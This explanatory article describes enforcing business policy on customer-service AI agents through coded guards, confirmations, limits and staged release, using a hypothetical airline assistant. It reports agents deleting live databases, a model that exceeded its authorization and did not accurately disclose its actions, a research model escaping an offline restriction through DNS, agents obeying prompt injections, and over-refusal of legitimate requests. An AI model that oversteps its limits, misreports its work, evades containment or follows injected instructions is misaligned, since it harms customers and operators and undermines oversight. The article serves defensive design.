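Rabanser and colleagues argue that systematic testing could have revealed the weakness before release, for example by checking whether the agent still followed a ban on deleting the database when testers reworded the instructions. That is plausible, but they made the argument after the event and didn't test Replit's agent. Even if the agent had passed such tests, it would still have been able to delete the database.

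### Unstated rules and unenforced rules

In both the Replit case and the PocketOS incident, an agent deleted a live database. In the PocketOS incident, the instruction hadn't confined the agent to the test system. AM-Bench measured the effect of leaving out such a rule. When agents weren't told a task's constraints, every run that finished the task broke one. In the Replit case, Lemkin had stated his rule, but no software enforced it.

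Applied to the airline's ban on changing basic economy tickets, the possibilities are:

| | No software enforces the rule | The change tool enforces the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **The prompt omits the rule** | The assistant changes the ticket, and has no reason not to. | The assistant may promise the change, but the tool rejects it. |
| **The prompt states the rule** | The assistant usually refuses, but sometimes changes the ticket. | The assistant usually refuses, and the tool rejects the change if it doesn't. |

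If the operator left the rule out of the prompt, adding it should help a great deal. If the rule is already there, repeating it in capitals will probably help much less, and the operator needs to change what the tool permits.

If the airline enforces a rule without stating it to the assistant, the assistant will offer customers changes that it then can't make. This is irritating, but the ticket stays as it was. It makes sense to both state and enforce any rule that software can check. Some rules are too vague for that. Software can't easily determine whether an illness is "serious", for example, so the airline has to rely on the model's judgment or have an employee decide.

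### Do stronger models stay within scope?

Newer models break fewer rules on customer-service tests, as the tenfold fall in violations on τ-bench's airline tasks showed. The checks covered exceptions made in response to emotional appeals, threats to complain or false claims of authority, among other things. But Rabanser and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, so the improvement is not evidence of resistance to prompt injection. In the competition, a model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and the easiest to attack.

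In September 2026, however, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems in internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform without checking back, and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

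The shelved model was better than its predecessors at finishing demanding tasks without human help, but did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of whether a model does what people want, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. It was also less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between reducing laziness and keeping a model within scope.

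The same trade-off could arise with a booking assistant. Say Mia is owed $300 and the refund tool returns an error. A model that gives up easily will apologize and pass her to an employee. A more persistent one might use its travel voucher tool to send her a $300 voucher, although nobody authorized vouchers for this purpose. She might well be pleased, and a test that measured only whether she was compensated would score the persistent model higher.

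The evidence from OpenAI has limits too. The news reports contain no rates, so it's unclear whether the model overstepped in one task in ten or one in a thousand. OpenAI also found the problem before release, so its tests can catch at least some of these failures. But GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, has a related problem. The UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

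As of September 29, the reports gave no new release date, and they differ on what OpenAI decided. Reporter.gr says OpenAI will not release the model to the public, while Mint says the company is working on safety before releasing "Astra or future models".

These findings are compatible because they come from different kinds of work. A τ-bench conversation is short, the policy is in the prompt, and the model has a small set of tools. OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra for long tasks with little supervision, where it is likely to meet obstacles and limits that nobody wrote down. A simple booking assistant is closer to τ-bench, so its operator can reasonably expect a newer model to follow the written policy better. That expectation is less safe if the operator also gives the assistant a web browser, email access and tasks that last for hours.

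### Training the model or limiting its authority

One defense against prompt injection is to train models to rank instructions by source. The operator's prompt has the highest priority, then the user's messages, and text that arrives in a document or tool result counts only as information. A model that had learned this perfectly could read a malicious note on a booking and keep answering Mia's question.

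Resistance differs a lot between models. In the competition, attacks on the most vulnerable model succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on the most resistant one. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a narrower test that used invented documents, found average attack success rates of 84% to 90% against three small open models, 56% against GPT-4o and 11% against Claude Sonnet 5. Neither study shows how much of the difference comes from training models to rank instructions. Success against Sonnet 5 also varied by kind of attack. Four kinds succeeded at most 5% of the time, so at least one other kind must have succeeded more often than the 11% average.

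Training can also protect customers from harms that limits on tools don't prevent. For example, a note on Mia's booking could lead the assistant to give her a fraudster's phone number as the airline's own. Removing the assistant's refund tool wouldn't prevent this, because the harm comes from the reply.

The other approach, which David C favors, is to assume that somebody will eventually mislead the model and to limit what it can do when that happens. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. He thinks an operator should treat every tool the model can call as if the attacker could call it directly, and should limit the tools with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job. His claim that prompt injection may never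 be solved is a judgment based on how current models work, not a proof, and it might not hold for models designed differently.

He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from somebody, it should have only that person's privileges. When the assistant handles Mia's messages, it could do only what she is entitled to do, so she would gain nothing by misleading it. When it reads a note from a travel agent, it would have only the agent's privileges. But if the rule were applied strictly, the assistant couldn't make a refund after reading a booking that contained text from somebody else. Many bookings might contain such text, so the assistant would send a lot of customers to employees.

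An operator can combine the two approaches, and their benefits multiply. Suppose attackers make 2,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs the airline $5,000, for a total loss of $100,000. A model that cuts the success rate to 0.1% reduces the loss to $10,000. With the old model, a refund tool that can pay no more than the customer's own fare, say $400, reduces it to $8,000. Using both reduces it to $800. The cap would probably help more than this, because fewer people would attack an assistant if they could gain only the price of their own ticket.

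It therefore makes sense to limit the booking assistant's tools first. The airline can do that itself, but it usually depends on another company to train the model. Training still matters for false statements and for mistakes made within those limits.

But limits can also fail. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline during training reached a public chatbot. It got around the restriction through a weakness in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. An airline that caps its refunds should therefore test that the tool rejects requests above the cap.

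## Checks that hold regardless of what the model decides

Beyond capping refunds, an operator can let the model work out what the customer wants and propose a tool call, then have ordinary program code, called a guard, decide whether the call runs. The guard relies on the airline's records rather than the model's conclusions, so it applies the same rules even if the model misreads the customer or follows an instruction hidden in a booking note (prompt injection).

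### A guard for the refund tool

To add a guard for refunds, the airline could start by merging its cancellation and refund tools. If they were separate, a cancellation could go through and the refund could then fail a check, leaving the customer with neither a ticket nor the money. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a similar partial failure in office software, where an agent updates a customer's record but fails to add the matching comment to a support ticket.

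The merged tool takes only one value from the model, which is the booking to refund. When the model proposes a call, the guard goes through these steps:

1. Check that the customer has logged in. The harness takes the customer's identity from the login, never from the conversation.
2. Check that the booking belongs to that customer.
3. Check that the fare is eligible. The customer must not have flown any part of the trip. The purchase must also be less than 24 hours old, or the airline must have cancelled the flight, or the ticket must be business class. If the only possible ground is insurance, the guard sends the case to an employee, who can judge the customer's reason.
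4. Calculate the amount from the fare paid, and select the original payment method. The model can't change either.
5. Check that no refund of this booking has finished or is in progress.
6. Show the customer a box that code has filled in, such as "Cancel New York–Los Angeles on May 14 and refund $400 to Visa ending 4417?" Only pressing the "Yes" button counts as confirmation. A "yes" in the chat doesn't.

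The customer may take an hour to press the button, so the guard repeats the other checks after the press. If they still pass, it records the refund as in progress and pays. If a lookup fails at any point, the guard blocks the call. Without this rule, the airline might pay every claim whenever its booking system was down.

### Three requests

Mia bought her basic economy ticket for $400 at 18:00 yesterday and asks for a refund at 15:00 today. She has logged in, the booking is hers, she hasn't flown, and the purchase is 21 hours old. The guard sets the amount at $400, finds no earlier refund and shows her the confirmation box. She presses "Yes" and the airline pays. If she had asked ten hours later, the model might still have proposed the refund, but the guard would have blocked it.

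Omar asks for a refund halfway through his trip because the airline has cancelled his flight home, and the model proposes one. The guard blocks the refund because he has already flown one leg, and it returns the rule that the refund would break. The model can then explain the rule and offer to transfer him to an employee.

Victor is dishonest. He gives the assistant a stranger's booking number and says that a manager has approved the refund. The model proposes the refund call, but the guard blocks it because the booking isn't his. He then asks for $9,000 back on his own $90 economy ticket, but the tool has no field for an amount. Finally he writes that his grandmother has died. He bought the ticket a week ago, so the guard blocks this refund too, and an employee has to decide whether to make an exception.

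A thief who has Mia's password would pass every check. The money would still go to Mia's card, but she could lose the trip.

### What each measure guarantees

The guard combines several measures, and the airline can add others around it.

| Measure | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool | The model can't choose the amount or the card | The model can pick the wrong one of the customer's bookings |
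| Per-user credentials | The booking system refuses access to other customers' bookings, even if the guard has a bug | Anyone with a stolen password has the same access |
| Guard | No refund breaks a rule in the code | Nobody may have coded the rule, and the model may never propose a refund that is due |
| Enforced confirmation | Nothing changes until somebody approves the exact change | Customers can approve without reading |
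| Limit on amounts | One refund can't exceed the limit | Many small refunds can add up |
| Protection against repeated execution | The same refund can't run twice | After a lost reply, the customer may have to wait |
| Fixed reply | Customers receive approved wording | The software may not recognize the topic |
| Escalation | An employee makes the decision | Employees make mistakes, and customers have to wait |

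*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) names two conditions for these guarantees. Every relevant action must go through the check before it takes effect, and the facts the check uses must be accurate. The guarantee would fail if someone forgot to route a second refund tool through the check, or if the booking system listed a flown leg as unflown.

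Confirmation protects customers only if it covers the exact change. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes enforcement software in which an approval is valid once, and only for the action, values and records that the customer saw. Without this restriction, a customer could approve a $70 change and the model could then make a $170 one.

A limit on each refund should be combined with a limit on the total. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass every individual check and still break the policy, for instance because the amounts add up to too much. If the airline allows $500 per refund and the assistant has 10,000 conversations a day, one refund in each could cost $5 million a day. A daily limit of $20,000 would prevent that. On the day of a storm, however, honest customers could reach the limit by mid-morning, so the assistant should then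 send further refund requests to employees instead of refusing them.

Repeated execution usually starts with a lost reply. The bank pays Mia, but the connection then fails, so the model receives an error and tries again. Sankar and colleagues' software records each action before running it and keeps the record if the outcome is unknown, so a second attempt fails. But if the bank never paid, Mia gets nothing until somebody looks into it.

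A fixed reply is sent only if the system recognizes the topic. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes an "Intent Guard" that stops a restricted request before the agent acts. It checks for keywords and can also compare the request's meaning with descriptions of restricted topics. If several topics match, a language model chooses one. Keyword checks can miss customers who use other words, and comparing meanings can also produce errors. The airline can therefore guarantee what its bereavement reply contains, but not that every bereaved customer will get it.

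Escalation is more dependable when recorded data triggers it than when it relies on the model to flag its own uncertainty. For example, code can send every refund above $1,000 to an employee.

### What records can't show

The airline's database records when Mia bought her ticket, but not whether a customer's grandmother has died. A guard can require an uploaded document and an employee's approval before it releases a bereavement refund. This guarantees that an employee approved the refund, but the document could still be forged.

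Code can't settle a vague rule either. Borkakoty and colleagues give the example of Amazon's requirement that returned items be in "unused condition". A programmer can't turn that into a reliable check until Amazon decides whether headphones somebody tried for two hours count as unused.

Some guards rely on facts from the conversation. One of Palumbo and colleagues' airline rules depends on the customer's reason for cancelling, and another blocks a booking with checked bags if the customer never asked for any. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), the group's published airline policy detects such statements by searching for listed keywords, so a customer who uses different words can escape the rule. *PolicyGuard* instead has a second language model read the conversation before each state-changing call. This should handle rewording better, but it replaces a fixed check with another model's judgment.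 Even a perfect reading of the conversation would show only what the customer claimed, not whether it was true.

The assistant's own replies are just as hard to check. Sankar and colleagues tested their guard software on DTap, a collection of attacks on agents. When the harm was in the reply rather than a tool call, attacks succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs with the guard and 41.0% without it. *NOMOS* (2026), which also turns written policies into checks on tool calls, does not cover rules about what an agent may say.

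Code can check parts of a reply, such as whether a refund amount matches the one the guard calculated. It has no general way to detect that "you can sort this out after your trip" is false, because that sentence contains no number to compare and whether it is true may depend on the fare.

### Turning a written policy into code

A long policy needs many guards, and someone has to write them. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, had language models do most of this work in advance. In the first step, the models find the policy passages that apply to each tool and write examples of permitted and forbidden requests. In the second, they write the guard's code, which is tested against the examples and revised until it passes or reaches a limit on attempts. An expert can correct the results of either step. During a conversation,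 only the finished code runs, and if it blocks a call, the agent gets an explanation.

The researchers wrote 61 tests by hand for the six τ-bench airline tools that change something. The best guards passed an average of 82% when people matched the rules to the tools, and 75% when a model did. For the worst tool, the figure was 54%. The guards also failed more often on requests they should have allowed than on ones they should have blocked. An airline would need to review such code before relying on it. But a faulty guard makes the same mistake every time, so a developer can reproduce the mistake and fix it permanently.

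They then ran the 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, ten times each.

| | One attempt succeeds (pass^1) | All ten succeed (pass^10) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 45.0% | 22.7% |
| Policy in the prompt, with guards | 68.5% | 50.0% |

Reminding the agent of the policy before every action raised pass^10 only to 27.3%, so enforcing the rules helped far more than repeating them.

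This experiment can't show how many legitimate requests the guards would block, because every task contained a forbidden one. A guard that blocked every call would probably have done well on many of these tasks. The experiment also used τ-bench's original answer keys, nearly half of which Cuadron and colleagues later corrected.

It's also unclear what the guards could check. Zwerdling and colleagues describe them as having access to the conversation, but *PolicyGuard* reports that the public code gives them no chat history. If so, the guards can't check whether a customer has confirmed. The airline's refund guard avoids this by taking the confirmation from a button. The method is now available outside research. According to Langflow's *Policies (Beta)*, developers can add it to their own agents as a trial component.

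### Extra care before state-changing actions

Cuadron and colleagues also studied which steps decide whether a run fails. Only 14% to 18% of the steps changed anything. They compared the number of these actions in each run with the number in a correct solution. Each extra or missing state-changing action cut the odds of success by 87% to 96% on the airline tasks, depending on the model, and by 55% to 92% on the shop tasks. (These ranges come from the results table, and the paper's introduction swaps them.) An extra or missing lookup cut the odds by at most 19%.

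Part of that contrast arises because τ-bench's scoring depends mainly on the final database, which only state-changing actions can alter. But only these actions can alter an airline's real records too, so it makes sense to concentrate safeguards on them.

Before a state-changing action, the SABER safeguard uses a second model to describe the proposed call in plain words and request the customer's confirmation. SABER also gives the agent a short reminder of the relevant rules and replaces old parts of the conversation with summaries. The table shows average success over three runs of the corrected tasks.

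| | Airline, without SABER | Airline, with SABER | Shop, without SABER | Shop, with SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |

Qwen3, the weakest model, gained the most. On the airline tasks, reminders and confirmations each added about ten points, and about twenty together. On the shop tasks, either one alone brought it to about 81%, better than the full system. GPT-5 succeeded in about five more runs out of 150 on the airline tasks, which could be chance, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse on the shop tasks.

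SABER makes mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out. After the customer answers, the model's next action runs without another check, so the model can go ahead even if she says no. Claude Sonnet 4 also simulated the customer, and it probably reads confirmation requests more carefully than someone booking a flight on a phone.

### Enforcement in customer-service conversations

Palumbo and colleagues call their enforcement software FORGE. An operator writes its rules in Datalog, a language for querying databases. For example, a rule might deny a cancellation if the agent has looked up the booking and no ground for cancelling applies. FORGE also records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action, so it can block an email that might contain secret data while allowing the same agent to send one that couldn't.

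FORGE was tested on τ²-bench's 50 airline and 114 shop tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, four times per task. All the agents had the policy in their prompts. With FORGE, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks. A guard can improve success because it blocks a wrong call before the database changes, and the agent learns why the call failed and can try a correct one.

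The software added little delay or cost. The median check took less than a millisecond, the median task took at most 7% longer, and the average cost of using the models rose by less than 4%. For the airline, waiting for customers to press "Yes" would take far longer than running the code.

Sankar and colleagues found no such improvement with five smaller Qwen models, which each attempted 278 tasks, for 1,390 conversations in total. Without a guard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden changes in 28 of those conversations. With the guard, they made none. Because the guard's own rules define "forbidden", this result shows that the software worked, but it doesn't show that the agents followed the entire policy.

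Their results also show why a guard should report its reason for blocking a call. The success rate fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the guard reported only that a call had not run. When it also named the failed rule and gave a hint, the rate was 70.9%, and the difference from 72.7% could be due to chance.

### Legitimate requests that get blocked

A guard that is too strict turns away customers who are entitled to help. Sankar and colleagues made two of their rules stricter than the benchmark's policy, and these rules alone accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls their guard stopped.

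A broad rule can prevent agents from completing many more ordinary tasks. Palumbo and colleagues also ran FORGE on AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, with rules that restrict what an agent may do after it has read untrusted text. The attack success rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

Even without a guard, a model refuses some legitimate requests. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had the policy in its prompt but still carried out a forbidden call in 14.8% of the conversations meant to provoke one, and it rejected 8.8% of legitimate requests. With a separately trained guard model, those rates fell to 8.2% and 7.5%. The guard is also a language model, so it provides no guarantee, but the result shows that stronger enforcement doesn't have to mean more refusals of legitimate requests.

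The airline can measure this by logging every blocked call and having employees review a sample. If the guard blocks 200 refunds a day and ten of a random 50 are legitimate, about 40 customers a day aren't getting money they're owed. Employees can use the log to find which rule to fix.

### Releasing the assistant in stages

Because the limits are in code, the airline can start with tight ones and loosen them as evidence comes in. At first the assistant only reads data, to answer questions and look up the customer's own bookings. When a customer wants a refund, it drafts the tool call for an employee to approve. The airline can compare these drafts with the employees' decisions before the model issues any refunds.

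How much a read-only stage limits an assistant depends on what the business's customers need. Sankar and colleagues let their DTap agents read data but not change anything. The success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, their success rate stayed at about 75%. An airline whose customers mostly ask about baggage could leave its assistant read-only for months. If most of them want to change flights, the stage will be more useful for collecting evidence than for saving staff time.

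Next, the assistant might make refunds of up to $100 each, with a limit on the daily total. If it makes 3,000 of them and gets 1% wrong, the airline loses at most $3,000. The same mistakes on $2,000 tickets would cost up to $60,000. If employees review all 3,000 refunds and find no mistakes, the zero-failure bound supports an error rate below about one in a thousand, but only for refunds like these. Tickets under $100 are nearly all economy, so the record is weak evidence about business-class refunds, which follow different rules. Each time the airline raises the limit or adds a tool, it should review the new cases closely again.

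When a reviewer or a complaint reveals a failure, a developer should add the conversation and the correct outcome to the tests. Rerunning the tests shows whether a later change brings the fault back, but the airline still needs new conversations to measure the failure rate.

When the airline switches to a new model, it needs to retest the whole system, including the guard. Even if the guard's code is the same, the new model may propose calls that the old one never did, and these can expose a missing rule. The airline can also lower the refund limit again until the new model has its own track record.

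### Would a fully coded policy make the model unnecessary?

If code decides who gets a refund, it's reasonable to ask why the airline needs a language model. Zwerdling and colleagues present agents as a more flexible replacement for business processes that programmers code by hand. Guards bring back some of that hand-written code and the work it requires.

The objection is right for simple cases. Mia's ticket is refundable until 18:00, and a "Cancel and refund" button beside her booking would be faster than a conversation. The button could use the same guard, so the airline would need little extra code.

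The model is useful when customers don't know which button they need. Someone might write, "My sister's wedding has moved to June and two of us are on this booking, what are my options?" The guard contains the rules for each possible action, but it can't work out from this message which actions would help, and it can't explain them.

Software can control much of the process while a model handles the language. In *STAGE* (2026), a program follows a map of the policy, gives the model one limited task at a time, checks the result and decides what happens next. This suits a procedure with fixed steps, such as disputing a bank charge, better than it suits the wedding question, where the customer may want to compare three options before choosing any.

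These checks don't have to take much code. Sankar and colleagues covered the enforceable rules for 43 tools, in a shop, an airline and a phone company, with 583 lines. But real company policies are longer and messier than a benchmark's. When Zwerdling and colleagues added unrelated shop rules to the airline policy, their model got worse at finding the right rules for each tool, and its combined score for accuracy and completeness fell from 0.80 to 0.65.

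Even complete code can't make the assistant do everything it should. *PolicyGuide* (2026) points out that guards on tool calls run only once the agent proposes a call. If the model wrongly tells Mia that basic economy is never refundable, it proposes no call, so the guard never runs. The airline can reduce this risk by having code work out in advance what each booking allows and add the result, such as "refundable until 18:00 today", to the model's context. The model then doesn't have to combine the rules itself, but it still has to tell Mia the result.
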